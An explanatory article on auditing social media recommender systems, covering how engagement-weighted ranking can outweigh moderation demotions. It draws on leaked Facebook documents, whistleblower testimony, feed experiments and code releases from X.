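# Audits of recommender systems in which engagement ranking outweighs content moderation

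## How feeds are ranked and how an audit detects a conflict with moderation

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts or videos a social media user sees, and in what order. Facebook, YouTube, X, TikTok and Instagram all use one to build feeds, and all rely heavily on predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time the software expects from each user. These companies also moderate content. Their staff, their classifiers (programs that sort posts into categories) and, on some platforms, outside fact-checkers judge certain posts to be false, hateful, low in quality or close to breaking a rule. Each such judgement is a moderation signal. Platforms delete some of these posts and leave many others up, but say they aim to limit how widely those spread.

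Ranking for engagement often conflicts with moderation. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more, on average, with content the closer it comes to the limit of what the platform allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) quote him in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Many of the staff had found the same negative relationship between quality and engagement in their own data.

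An audit of a recommender system systematically measures what the system shows and to whom. The Digital Services Act (DSA) now gives such audits a legal basis in the European Union. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) summarises the act as requiring platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, naming recommender design as one source of those risks, and giving vetted researchers access to non-public data. How much an auditor can establish depends on the stage of producing the feed at which moderation acts.

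### From millions of posts to a ranked list

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the four stages of a typical feed from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives the same four. First, a filter removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough model then selects candidates, perhaps 500 out of millions, that might interest the user. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate. A final pass changes the order to account for things the individual scores don't reflect, such as whether five posts in a row come from one account.

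The number of candidate posts gathered for each request varies by platform and year. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that X's 2023 code gathered about 1,500, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. Bekavac and Mayer put the figure at about 1,700 for the 2025 version.

At the scoring stage, a machine-learning model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

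$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that action. If a reply has a weight of 10 and a like has a weight of 1, a post with a 5% chance of a reply and a 20% chance of a like scores 10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.7. The company can check the probabilities against what users go on to do, but it can't use its logs to show that a weight is correct, because the weights are its choice about how much a reply or a like is worth.

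Because the formula is a sum, more of one kind of reaction makes up for less of another. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility" and argue that it favours low-credibility sources (publishers that independent raters list as often unreliable), whose posts draw many quick likes and reposts and fewer written replies. For the same reason, enough expected engagement will offset any penalty that a company includes in the sum.

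After scoring posts, the ranking software adjusts the scores. Bekavac and Mayer traced how X's 2025 code handled a reply from an account that the viewer does not follow. With the default settings, the software multiplied the score by 0.75 because the post was a reply and by 0.75 again because the viewer did not follow the account, which left 56.25% of the original score. The software then applied further filters and mixed in advertisements.

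X has since replaced the prediction model, but it still scores each post by adding up weighted predictions. In the notes to its May 2026 code release, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that a model built on Grok, the company's large language model, predicts for each post. Some actions have negative weights, so a post loses points if the viewer would probably mute, block or report it. These terms resemble moderation, but they predict how one viewer will react, while a moderation signal is the platform's own judgement of the post.

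### Where moderation acts

A platform can act on a moderation signal in four ways. It can remove the post. It can leave the post up but make it ineligible for recommendation, so that only followers may still come across it. It can demote the post by lowering its ranking score. Or it can attach a label, a notice to readers that need not change the score.

Removed or ineligible posts cannot be recommended, however much engagement the platform predicts for them. A demoted post can still be recommended, but it ranks lower than it otherwise would. Facebook uses both methods, according to Meta. Its software leaves posts flagged for rule violations out of the pool from which it builds a feed. It then predicts whether each remaining post is "problematic" and should be distributed less, and combines that prediction with the engagement predictions into a single "relevance score". The inputs that Meta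 lists include whether a fact-checker has rated the post false or partly false.

In X's outline of May 2026, a visibility filter removes spam, violence and gore after the software has picked the top posts, and no scoring step demotes flagged posts. The 2025 code used labels from Grok in more places: four filters, the ranking model and one of the multipliers applied after the model. A switch controls all of these uses, and it is off in the published version.

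Cunningham and colleagues separate the core ranking algorithm, which is the weighted sum of engagement predictions, from the full algorithm, which often has hundreds of further terms. Many of those are quality scores, which belong to the post and stay the same whoever is looking. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, prints a simplified full formula that he takes from Thorburn and colleagues:

Value = 1 · Pr(like) + 3 · Pr(comment) + 10 · Pr(share) + 4 · (expected dwell time) − 6 · Pr(fake account) − 7 · Pr(low-quality news) − 10 · Pr(clickbait)

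Dwell time is the time a user spends looking at the post. An example with made-up probabilities shows how the negative terms affect ranking. One post has a 0.4 chance of a like, 0.3 of a comment and 0.5 of a share. A second post has chances of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, and dwell time is equal. On the core terms, the first post scores 6.3 and the second scores 1.1. If a classifier is 80% sure that the first post is low-quality news, that post loses 5.6 points and falls to 0.7, below the second. If its chance of a share then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, it scores 1.7 and ranks above the second post again, even though the classifier is still 80% sure that it is low-quality news.

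### When a demoted post still comes first

Platforms can also demote a post by cutting its whole score by a percentage. Suppose a flagged post scores 10 and an ordinary post scores 4. A 50% demotion lowers the flagged post's score to 5, so it still ranks first. It would take a cut of more than 60% to move it to second. If the ordinary post had scored 6, the 50% demotion would have been enough.

A post whose score is halved still ranks above every post that originally scored less than half as much, and a 90% cut leaves it above every post that scored less than a tenth as much. The effect of a demotion therefore depends on the scores of the other posts in the feed. The same flagged post, with the same penalty, can drop too low to be seen for a user whose friends have posted a lot and stay at the top for a user with little else to see.

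Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported from internal Facebook documents that the average post scored a few hundred, while a few posts reached as much as a billion. A company data scientist had found in 2019 that scores had no upper limit. Facebook could halve the score of a post its software classified as bad, but a post with a billion points would still have half a billion. Pushing it below the average would have taken a cut of more than 99.9999%. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Merrill and Oremus give no count of these posts, so the episode shows that demotion can fail in this way, but not how often it did.

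Outsiders can seldom do this calculation themselves. When Facebook published guidelines on what it demotes, its head of integrity policy, Jason Hirsch, told Press Gazette that the company would keep the strength of each demotion private "for adversarial reasons". New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* objected that without a definition of "demotion", outsiders could not tell whether a demoted post goes to the bottom of the feed or somewhere in the middle, where a user who kept scrolling would still see it. Facebook also lets users adjust how strongly it demotes low-quality posts in their own feeds, so there may be no single figure to publish.

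### Four explanations for the same result

An auditor finds a false and popular post near the top of a feed. At least four different things could have happened.

There may have been no moderation signal for the ranking to override. Fact-checking takes time, and a new post can spread before anyone has ruled on it. Li and Gao judge posts by the site they link to because no verdict on a post's claims exists when the software first recommends it. In such cases, any fault lies in detection.

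Perhaps a signal existed and the software applied the demotion as designed, but predicted engagement outweighed it. The flagged post with 10 points and Facebook's post with a billion are both examples.

The company may also have weakened the demotion, or declined to launch a stronger one, because a test showed a loss of engagement. Engagement still outweighs moderation in that case, but through a management decision rather than the ranking formula. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted an internal Facebook document under which a proposed fix would not launch if it meant a "material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions", the measure that Facebook's ranking then promoted. Such decisions depend heavily on how long the test runs. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical launch experiment at one to two weeks. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed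 as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. A company that decides after two weeks will tend to see the early loss of engagement from moderation and miss the later gain.

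The last possibility is a malfunction, in which the signal exists but the software fails to act on it. Search Engine Land, citing the Verge, described a Facebook ranking fault that lasted six months and increased worldwide views of normally demoted content by up to 30%.

An override is any case in which a post keeps or gains reach despite a moderation signal that should limit it. This includes cases where engagement outweighs a demotion, where the company has weakened the demotion, and where the demotion malfunctions. It excludes posts that nobody had flagged. Engagement is the cause only if it outweighed the demotion or led the company to weaken it. The remedies also differ, because better classifiers will not keep an uncapped engagement score from outweighing a demotion, and a larger penalty will not fix a bug.

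Many audits cannot tell these cases apart because the auditor sees only the finished feed. Bekavac and Mayer note that studies of outputs can show how a system behaves but not why. In a 2025 review they cite, only one of 176 algorithm audits had inspected source code, and that one concerned news apps. Published code can also be incomplete. X's 2025 release names safety labels such as "DoNotAmplify" but omits the conditions that trigger them, and it lists all 30 ranking weights as 0.0 because X sets the real values elsewhere. In all, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where running code depends on something that X withheld, so a reader can learn that a mechanism for demotion exists but not whether it is switched on.

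A visible label on a post narrows the possible explanations for its reach, because it proves that the platform had a moderation signal. The auditor must also know when the platform added the label, because reach gained before that moment counts as slow detection rather than a conflict between ranking and moderation.

### Amplification and its baseline

Most audits express their results as amplification, which is how much more exposure a kind of content gets under the platform's ranking than under a stated baseline. The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. If posts from low-credibility sources make up 12% of a ranked feed and 8% of a chronological one, the ratio is 12 / 8 = 1.5. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 1 from this ratio and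 reports the result as a percentage, which would be 50% in this example. It computes the rates for each account first and then averages across accounts, so that a few very active accounts cannot dominate the result.

A ratio doesn't show the absolute size of a change. A rise from 8% to 12% of the feed and a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% both give a ratio of 1.5, but the first adds forty posts per thousand and the second adds one. For rare content such as toxic posts, Morosini and colleagues therefore also use the difference between the two rates, which can be calculated even on days when the chronological feed contains no such posts.

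The choice of baseline can change the verdict. Take the ranked feed at 12% and set it against three baselines, all with invented figures:

| Baseline | Low-credibility share in the baseline | Amplification of the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 8% | 1.5 |
| Chronological feed that keeps the platform's quality filters | 6% | 2.0 |
| The same ranked feed with demotions switched off | 15% | 0.8 |

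Every row compares the same ranked feed with a different baseline. The feed amplifies low-credibility sources relative to the first two baselines. The bottom row isolates the effect of the demotions, which cut exposure to those sources by a fifth. A ratio above 1 against a chronological feed can occur even when every demotion works as intended, so it does not establish that engagement ranking has overridden moderation.

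A chronological feed is not neutral either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models one in which an account's visibility is strictly proportional to how much it posts. A publisher that posts thirty times a day gets thirty times the space of one that posts once, and a ranked feed that reduces this will seem to suppress the publisher. The two feeds also usually draw on different pools of posts. X's ranked For You feed includes strangers' posts and its chronological Following feed does not, so Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio reflects the whole change of feed, not just the ranking. When platforms run the comparison themselves, the chronological version often still has some quality filters and diversity rules, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so both feeds include some moderation.

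For the same reason, a low ratio is weak evidence about the effect of engagement ranking alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies, one of Facebook and Instagram and one of Twitter, that found more low-quality content in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. The ranked feeds in both studies also used quality signals, which may explain the result instead of the engagement predictions.

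### How auditors gather evidence

The cheapest method is to set up test accounts and record what the platform recommends to them. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 test accounts on X in November 2024, using a language model to choose what each account liked and followed according to a fixed persona. In a user panel, volunteers let researchers record what appears in their real feeds. In a paired-feed study, researchers compare a ranked and a chronological feed collected for the same person. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this on Twitter, and *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reuses their work.

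Other designs measure the effects of a change. Platforms run internal experiments in which they randomly assign users to different rankings. Twitter's, published with Ferenc Huszár and other researchers, covered about two million people. Outsiders can approximate this with a reranking experiment, in which a browser extension reorders real users' feeds at random. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) points to a guide by Piccardi and colleagues that covers moving posts up, moving them down and editing their content. In a natural experiment, researchers compare exposure before and after the platform makes a change for its own reasons or introduces a fault.

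Simulation from published code is the most indirect method. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and then swapped one scoring rule for another. No outsider could run that test on the live platform.

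## Facebook's internal tests of demoting harmful posts

The clearest evidence of a company weakening a moderation signal to protect engagement comes from Facebook's own staff. The company's researchers could see the ranking scores and run tests on real users. Much of this evidence became public in 2021, after lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave Congress thousands of pages of internal documents and 17 American news organisations read a redacted version. News reports on the tests often give the direction of an effect without its size, and seldom say how long a test ran.

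### The points of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to promote "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). In practice the software began to reward reactions, comments and reshares more heavily than clicks. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives the weights from one of the leaked documents:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
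| Reshare | 5 |
| Comment, message in a group, or RSVP to a public event | 15 |
| Comment, message or reshare with a photo, video or link | 30 |

In an invented example, the software predicts how 1,000 viewers would respond to each of two posts. A family photo would draw 200 likes (200 points), 20 "love" reactions (100) and 10 comments (150), for a total of 450 points. A post about a political scandal would draw 40 likes (40 points), 60 "angry" reactions (300), 30 reshares (150), 20 plain comments (300) and 5 comments with links (150), for a total of 940. The scandal post would score more than twice as high as the photo despite drawing fewer interactions (155 against 230).

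Comments objecting to a post count toward its score the same as any other comments. In a December 2019 report titled "We are Responsible for Viral Content", a Facebook researcher wrote that people who comment to complain don't know that the software counts the complaint as engagement and will show them more similar posts. The researcher also wrote that users had told Facebook what they wanted to see more of, and that the company had ignored them for "business reasons".

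### Angry reactions and the reshare boost

In November 2019 another researcher reported that shares and "angry" and "haha" reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political and health misinformation, and anti-vaccine posts. By January 2020 Facebook had cut the weight of an angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 it cut it to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), company data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Facebook replied that it keeps working to understand which content creates negative experiences so it can distribute that content less.

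Facebook detected no loss of engagement from this change, which is evidence against the assumption that less harmful content must mean less engagement. The change was also limited. Cutting the weight of angry reactions from 1.5 points to zero lowers the scandal post's score from 730 to 640, still well ahead of the family photo, because the remaining points come from comments and reshares.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to how the Washington Post told this story. The Post's headline was about anger, but Facebook had given all the new reactions, including "love", the same five points. The objection is fair about Facebook's intentions, but it doesn't affect the finding that angry reactions clustered on bad content.

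Reshares received a separate boost. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) quotes a leaked explanation of how it worked. A model predicted whether a viewer would reshare a post and how many reactions, comments and further reshares would follow among the viewer's friends. This prediction was the main source of points for newspapers and politicians, because MSI did not count the chance that a viewer would simply like their posts.

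In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who later spoke for Facebook as its head of app integrity, proposed to Zuckerberg that the company remove the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The Wall Street Journal reported from her memo that Zuckerberg was open to a test but attached the "material tradeoff" condition quoted earlier. Facebook seems to have partly adopted her proposal. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, notes that health and civic information may have counted for less from spring 2020.

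### Predicting which posts are "bad for the world"

Facebook was deciding how much to reward angry reactions and reshares, which are engagement signals. Its "P(Bad for the World)" experiments, where P stands for probability, involved a moderation signal instead. Facebook engineers and data scientists posted the results on the company's internal network in November 2020. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reviewed a summary of the results and described them in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

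The team first asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to answer "bad for the world" for posts that had reached many people. The team then trained a classifier to predict which other posts users would consider bad, and had the feed demote those posts.

In early tests, demotion made objectionable posts less visible, but users also opened Facebook less often. The company calls each visit a "session", and executives watch the number of sessions closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. The team then tested demoting a larger set of posts, each less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook adopted this version.

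The broad demotion may have reduced engagement so little because it was weak. A small cut to a post's score changes the order of a feed only where two scores are already close, and swapping those posts loses little engagement. This explanation is a guess, because Roose and colleagues do not report how strong the demotions were.

These experiments are the closest thing in the leaked record to a controlled demonstration of engagement overriding moderation. The classifier and the strong demotion both worked, and the team said it changed course because sessions fell. Still, the adopted version also demoted these posts, so users presumably saw fewer of them than before the experiments. The signal was also imprecise. A user might well call an accurate report of a massacre "bad for the world", and a classifier trained on such answers will demote some true and important news.

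It's also unclear whether the loss of sessions would have lasted. If it would have faded, as the loss from the quality terms did in the two-year Facebook trial described earlier, then Facebook gave up the strong demotion because of a temporary loss. No published account mentions a longer test.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, answered that no change to the News Feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". He said that virtually every product decision involves tensions, and that the company had a framework called "Better Decisions" to make sure its decisions were accurate and served people's experience. He added that the people who had talked to the reporters had no decision-making authority. Osborne's statement could be true if sessions were one reason among several, but no other reason appears in the team's summary.

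### The "hate bait" classifier

Facebook also limited a classifier that detected "hate bait", posts that don't strictly break the rules on hate speech but provoke many hateful comments. Its reasons had less to do with engagement. Two people with knowledge of the discussions told Roose and colleagues that Facebook demoted these posts only in groups, because the policy team had determined that demoting them on pages, which publishers use, would mainly affect right-wing outlets. Policy executives also vetoed the expansion of a tool called "correct the record", which would have told users afterwards that they had interacted with false news. They feared that the notices would go disproportionately to people who had shared stories from right-wing sites.

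Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed both accounts. He said that "correct the record" had been less effective than hoped. He argued that applying a hate-bait demotion to pages could unfairly punish publishers for what their followers wrote, and would let bad actors reduce a page's reach by spamming it with toxic comments. He denied that political concerns or lower usage had stopped either project.

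His second point about hate bait is strong, since strangers could trigger the demotion to suppress someone else's post. It doesn't fully explain where Facebook drew the line, because people can spam groups too, although a group's moderators have more control over who gets in. If the two insiders are right, management overrode a moderation signal because it feared a political backlash, and a different engagement formula would not have changed the decision.

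### Three test accounts in 2019

Facebook's researchers also tested what the feed showed to different users. In 2019 they created three accounts, posing as a user in India, an American conservative called "Carol Smith" and an American liberal called "Karen Jones". The accounts engaged only with what Facebook recommended. CBS News reports that within days Jones was seeing "Moscow Mitch" memes, which mocked the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, while the recommendations led Smith toward the QAnon conspiracy theory. The Indian account's feed filled with inflammatory and graphic material about border clashes with Pakistan. The researcher who ran that account wrote that they had seen more images of dead people in three weeks than in their whole life before.

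A Facebook spokesperson called the Smith project "a perfect example of research the company does to improve our systems" and said it had helped inform the decision to remove QAnon from the platform.

Facebook had not yet removed QAnon when the test ran, and CBS News mentions no flag on the posts that Smith saw, so the recommender may have had no moderation signal to override. The same goes for the memes, which were ordinary political mockery. The Indian case is more troubling because platforms do try to detect graphic violence, but it is unclear from the description whether anyone had flagged those images. A test account that accepts every recommendation also behaves like an extreme user. Three such accounts, with no unranked feed for comparison, show where the recommendations could lead but not how many people ended up there.

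### What happened when Facebook switched ranking off

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher all but shut off the News Feed's ranking for 0.05% of users. Kantrowitz (2021), in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, reported the test from a leaked document, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes his findings at length. Engagement dropped significantly, and users hid 50% more posts. They saw more posts from groups and twice as many from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. They also spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting and saw more advertisements, which earned Facebook more money.

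The researcher took the increase in hidden posts as a sign that users liked the feed less. Some of the increase may have occurred because people who scroll further see more posts they might hide. But the other results fit the researcher's interpretation, and ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021) describes Facebook's experiments of this kind as evidence that users benefit from ranking.

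Techdirt also concluded that a company interested only in revenue would have left ranking off. One experiment is too little evidence for that, as Techdirt partly concedes, because annoyed users may eventually leave and the company would then lose the extra advertising revenue.

Users kept complaining about the quality of posts from public pages, so Facebook's ranking demoted them. "We reduce the distribution of these posts massively," the researcher wrote. Turning ranking off therefore removed this demotion too. A user who moves to an unranked feed avoids the extra weight ranking gave to anger and comments, but also loses whatever protection the ranking provided.

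### An outside test of the 2018 change

Facebook's documents show what staff believed the 2018 points had done. Germano and colleagues tried to measure the effect from outside, starting with a model of how it might arise. In their model, people choose among news items, and the platform ranks each item by its popularity:

$$\text{popularity} = \text{clicks} + \eta \times \text{highlights}$$

A highlight is a like or a share, and η is the extra weight the platform gives it. The model also allows each item some starting popularity. If a balanced article and an extreme one each have 100 clicks, and 5 readers highlight the first and 30 the second, the articles tie when η is 0. When η is 5, the balanced article has 125 points and the extreme one has 250, so the extreme one moves up and gets more clicks and highlights.

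The model assumes that people with extreme views are more likely to highlight what they read, based on earlier studies of political sharing. Under this assumption, raising η increases engagement, polarisation and misinformation, measured as the average distance between the items people click and the truth. If everyone is equally likely to highlight, the result reverses, because most readers in the model hold views near the truth and their highlights push accurate items up. According to the paper, this reversal should occur for subjects that nobody has politicised. The paper proposes taxing platforms on each highlight to make a high η less profitable.

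They then treated Facebook's 2018 change as a rise in η and looked for its effects in surveys, using difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. The Italian data were 26,558 responses collected by the polling company Ipsos between June 2017 and June 2018. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate range of centre-left to centre-right. Afterwards, that share rose by 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among people who did not. The gap became statistically significant in the third month.

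Hostility between supporters of different parties also rose more among the internet users, by 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57, or about 0.12 standard deviations. The article's text gives 0.9 standard deviations, which is inconsistent with its table.

The US analysis compared Facebook users with users of other social media, using 11,234 responses to Pew Research Center surveys. The share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative was 19% before the change, and it rose by 4.4 to 7.3 percentage points more among Facebook users than among the others. One of the four estimates is not statistically significant by the usual standards.

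These effects are sizeable for a change in ranking weights, and the weights may not have caused all of them. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, so internet use stands in for it. Italy also held a general election in the middle of the period. The results hold when January to March 2018 is excluded, but in the months after the vote, people who followed politics online may still have reacted to the outcome differently from people who watched it on television. The American surveys came at irregular intervals between January 2016 and July 2019, which makes it hard to check whether the two groups were already diverging.

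Besides raising the weight on sharing, the 2018 update multiplied interactions between people who were not friends by 0.3 to 0.5, which in the model is a separate cause of polarisation. The surveys support the claim about polarisation. They recorded what people thought but not what their feeds contained, so they can't test the claim about misinformation or show whether any demotion failed.

### What people post

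A ranking formula also affects what people post, because those who want an audience learn which posts it promotes. In April 2019 European political parties complained to Facebook that the 2018 change had pushed them toward provocative content and more extreme policy positions. One Polish party said its social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, according to CBS News. A Facebook employee wrote that many parties, including those that had "shifted strongly to the negative", worried about the long-term effects on democracy. A researcher's December 2019 memo described the same behavior among ordinary users, who were "posting ever more outrageous things to get comments and reactions".

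The parties had a motive to blame Facebook for their own choices, and the Polish figures were self-reported by one party. But the complaint carries some weight because it went against the interest of a party that was benefiting from negative posts.

Facebook replied that the 2018 change was meant to improve people's experience by favouring posts that inspire interactions, "particularly conversations between family and friends". The company denied that the change was "the source of the world's divisions", and cited research showing that some partisan divisions had grown for decades before social media existed. It also said that it runs experiments constantly and considers thousands of metrics before showing anyone a post. Stepanov added that the rankings change with new data from user surveys. In February 2021 the company began testing a feed with less political content on a small percentage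 of users in the United States and Canada, and that October it extended the test to other countries.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes a general argument from this kind of effect. He argues that people who post learn which messages the ranking rewards, and that this gradually changes what is available for anyone to see. His article is a commentary with no new measurements, but the argument points to a gap in most of the evidence above. When Facebook gives a new ranking to a small random group, both that group and everyone else still see posts written for the old ranking. If removing the points for anger would lead parties to write calmer posts, a small test won't detect it, because parties won't change their media strategy for a fraction of a percent of the audience. Germano and colleagues' model also leaves out this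 effect, since its supply of news items doesn't respond to the ranking. Both kinds of study may therefore underestimate a formula's effect once a whole platform adopts it.

### Insider accounts from 2026

Most of the documents discussed so far date from 2018 to 2020. Lawsuits in California over children's use of social media have since made more public, according to The Markup's *We’re basically pushers* (2026), but the release described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* concerns teenagers' health, not demotion. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior data analyst at Meta, Facebook's parent company, told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research because a famous leak had shown him the danger of outsiders misinterpreting it.

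The main evidence on borderline content (posts that a platform considers harmful but allows) in later years is testimony. In March 2026, Marianna Spring and Mike Radford of the BBC published interviews with more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders, in an article that MyJoyOnline republished. A former Meta engineer whom they call "Tim" said that his team had worked on reducing borderline content until management told the team to allow more of it, while Meta was losing users to TikTok. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said. Tim attributed the decision to a senior vice-president who, he believed, reported directly to Zuckerberg.

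If this account is accurate, Meta deliberately weakened a demotion to win back engagement, which goes further than anything in the P(Bad for the World) documents. But the account relies on one anonymous man's memory of what his managers told him. The BBC published no document containing the order and no measurement of how much more borderline content users saw.

Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, spoke under his own name and handed over dozens of internal documents. According to one, bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels, Instagram's short-video format, than in comments on the main Instagram feed. Hate speech was 19% more prevalent and incitement to violence 7%. In another, staff wrote that because outrage draws so much engagement, "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". Motyl said that safety staff needed the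 Reels team's agreement to launch a protective feature, and that the team had reason to refuse because "toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic". The documents are good evidence that Meta knew of the problem, but Motyl's account is the only evidence of the refusals.

Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommender from 2020 to 2024, described a division of labour in which engagement ranking would outweigh moderation without anyone intending it. He said the ranking engineers saw each video as "just an ID" and relied on a separate safety team to remove harmful ones. TikTok called the whistleblowers' allegations "fabricated claims" and said it invests in technology to stop harmful content from being viewed.

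Meta also flatly denied this, saying, "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong." A spokesperson said the company had strict policies to protect users, had invested significantly in safety over the past decade and had introduced accounts with built-in protections for teenagers.

On 24 March 2026 British MPs questioned Rebecca Stimson, Meta's UK public policy director, about one of Motyl's documents, in which staff had written that the financial incentives created by Facebook's algorithms did not appear to match the company's mission. Stimson replied that the documents were "several years out of date" and did not reflect changes made to the algorithm in 2018 or more recent changes to advertising (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026). Her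 objection to the documents' age is reasonable, but citing 2018 is a strange defence, because the best-known ranking change of that year made a comment worth fifteen likes.

Stimson also told the MPs that when fact-checkers label a post and Meta ranks it lower, the post can get "up to 80% to 90% less engagement". She gave no figure for the typical post. Meta still demotes labelled posts outside the United States.

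## Two changes in Facebook's demotions: the 2020 election and the 2021–22 fault

Facebook strengthened its demotions for several weeks around the US presidential election of 3 November 2020. A software fault weakened them from October 2021 to March 2022. As far as outsiders know, the ranking points for likes, comments and shares stayed much the same in both periods, so changes in what users saw give some idea of the effect of demotion.

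### The emergency measures of 2020

In the days after the 2020 election, Facebook staff told Zuckerberg that misleading stories about discarded ballots and miscounted votes were among the most popular news on the platform. They proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality" (NEQ), a secret score that Facebook gave each news publisher based on signals about the quality of its journalism. The score usually played a minor role in ranking, but Zuckerberg agreed to raise its weight, according to three people who spoke to Roose and colleagues.

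NEQ is a moderation signal about a publisher rather than a post, so giving it more weight increases the reach of even a careless CNN story and reduces the reach of even an accurate Breitbart story. Employees said that CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible after the change, while Breitbart and the left-wing page Occupy Democrats became less visible.

At a staff meeting, workers asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters there had "never been a plan to make these permanent", and in December Facebook confirmed that it had lowered the weight again. Osborne called the earlier increase "a temporary change" in a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald republished as *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*.

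The NEQ change was one of 63 emergency measures, which Facebook called "break glass" measures. Most remain secret. Dean Jackson, who investigated social media for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, co-wrote a leaked memo that describes twelve of them. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) explains one called "proportional demotion", which reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement. At 90% confidence, for example, the post lost 90% of its distribution.

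Internal messages suggest that this worked well, but only if Facebook also acted on low-confidence predictions, which executives at first resisted. They had some reason to resist, because if the classifier's confidence is accurate, seven in ten of the posts it flags at 30% confidence are wrongly flagged.

Jackson gives rough dates for when Facebook withdrew some of the measures:

| Measure | When Facebook withdrew it | What happened after 6 January 2021 |
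|---|---|---|
| Proportional demotion of likely hate speech and incitement | Early December 2020 | Facebook restored it |
| Demotion of posts with keywords about voter fraud | 30 November 2020 | Facebook restored it until the end of January |
| Demotion of users who repeatedly posted false content | December 2020 | Facebook restored it temporarily |
| Demotion of videos from low-NEQ publishers | Not withdrawn when Meta gave the committee its list | Still in place |
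| No recommendations for groups less than 21 days old | Never, as far as the public knows | Still in place |

It's unclear whether Facebook gave up the NEQ change to protect engagement. Some employees have claimed that Facebook ended the safeguards for the sake of growth, but no published document records a loss of visits from this change, though one does for the P(Bad for the World) tests. There is stronger evidence that growth was the reason for dropping some of the restrictions on groups. According to Jackson, Facebook dropped those after an internal study found that reducing harm greatly slowed the growth of groups.

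### A chronological feed with more untrustworthy content

While Facebook was introducing and withdrawing these measures, academics were working with Meta to compare ranked and chronological feeds in an experiment on the same platform. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The researchers recruited American adults through invitations on Facebook and Instagram and randomly assigned them to one feed or the other from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

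Compared with a chronological feed, ranking on Facebook increased one kind of bad content and reduced another. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. Neither change was statistically significant on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and participation did not differ detectably from those of the control group.

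So Facebook's ranking reduced content from untrustworthy sources but increased rude content, though the company says it wants to limit both. This may be because fact-checkers' verdicts gave Facebook a strong moderation signal for untrustworthy sources, while its signal for rudeness was weaker and rudeness also attracts the comments that ranking rewarded. The experiment can't test this because it replaced the whole ranking at once.

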